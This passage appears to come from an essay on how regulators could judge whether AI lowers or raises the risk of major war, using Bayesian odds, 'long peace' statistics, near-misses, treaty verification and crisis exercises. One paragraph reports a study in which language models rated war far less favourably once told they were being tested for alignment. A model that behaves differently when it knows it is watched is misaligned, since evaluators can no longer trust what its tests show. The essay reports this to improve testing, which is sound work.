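Suppose a major war happens on average once every 50 years, and a new technology halves that rate. If wars start independently at a constant rate, the chance of no major war in *t* years is e^(−*t*/50) without the technology and e^(−*t*/100) with it.

| Years without a major war | Chance without the technology | Chance with it | Strength of the evidence that it works |
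|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

A regulator who started out undecided should be only about 62% confident that the technology reduces the risk of war after fifty peaceful years. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 300 years of peace.

Even 300 years is optimistic, because it assumes that no war happens in that time. If a technology halves the rate of war, the chance of 300 peaceful years is still only 5%. Each war is 2 to 1 evidence against that reduction. With those wars included, the evidence would take nearly 1,000 years on average to reach 20 to 1 in favor.

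Historians and statisticians have the same difficulty showing that the "long peace" since the Second World War reflects a lower risk of war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every 6.2 years before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. But when he simulated a constant underlying risk, most runs contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

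Other methods produce different results. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found that the statistical pattern of battle deaths changed in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. Even if these dates are right, they don't show what caused the changes. Nuclear weapons, trade and international institutions all changed after 1945, and a decline in war after the arrival of advanced AI would probably have several possible explanations too.

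Claims that AI slightly raises the risk of war are just as hard to test. Fifty peaceful years would count against the claim that AI makes major wars 10% more frequent by a factor of only about 1.1, and a war would count in its favour by the same factor.

A war can leave evidence of its cause, though. If investigators found that a government had attacked because an AI system reported missiles that didn't exist, the case against such systems would become much stronger. A war that AI prevented would usually leave no such evidence. The harm is therefore easier to confirm afterwards than the benefit, but that is no reason for a regulator to assume in advance that the harm is more likely.

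### Evidence from treaties, near-misses and exercises

In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says that information about where, why and between whom wars were fought might shorten the time needed to show that the risk of war has fallen. A regulator could similarly look at the steps by which AI is supposed to prevent a war.

Near-misses might reveal a reduction in risk sooner than wars would, because they happen more often. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If dangerous false alarms happened once a year, fifty times as often as wars, and AI halved their number, the evidence for a reduction would reach 20 to 1 in about 20 years on average. But governments keep many of these incidents secret, and better sensors might uncover more of them.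 AI could also reduce the number of false alarms while giving officers less time to recognise those that remained.

Treaty verification is easier to test. Two governments could hide mock weapons at agreed sites and measure how many the AI system found and how often it raised a false alarm. The evidence would be stronger if rivals signed a treaty they had previously rejected as impossible to check, then used the system to find and correct violations. The regulator's estimate of how much such a treaty reduced the risk of war would still depend partly on its prior beliefs.

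Governments could also test AI advisers in crisis exercises. They could have some teams of officials use an AI system and others work without it, then compare how well the teams recognised false alarms and found settlements. The same exercises could measure whether AI made officials act too quickly.

However, the model might behave differently in a real crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. For nine models, the most influential factor changed from the chance of winning to civilian deaths. Exercises would be more informative if the prompts looked like those in ordinary use and gave no hint of a test.

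### Whether to exclude benefits that nobody can measure

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. War statistics can't show that it helps, but it is cheap, and there are good reasons to think that rivals should be able to talk in a crisis. A regulator could avoid the difficulties above by refusing to count any reduction in the risk of war that nobody can measure directly, but would then have to give the direct line no credit either.

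The rule would also have to exclude AI's threat to nuclear deterrence, because nobody has measured that. It would then count AI's net effect on war as zero, even if the evidence on individual steps suggested that AI made war more likely or less likely.

A fairer approach would count a benefit to the extent that the evidence supports it. Suppose war accounts for 4 points of the company's 10% background risk, and tests suggest a 25% chance that a verification tool would cut those 4 points by a fifth. The expected benefit is 0.2 points, which would barely offset a system that adds 4 points of risk. But if the tool worked without that system and itself added only 0.05 points, leaving out the benefit would make a protective tool look harmful.
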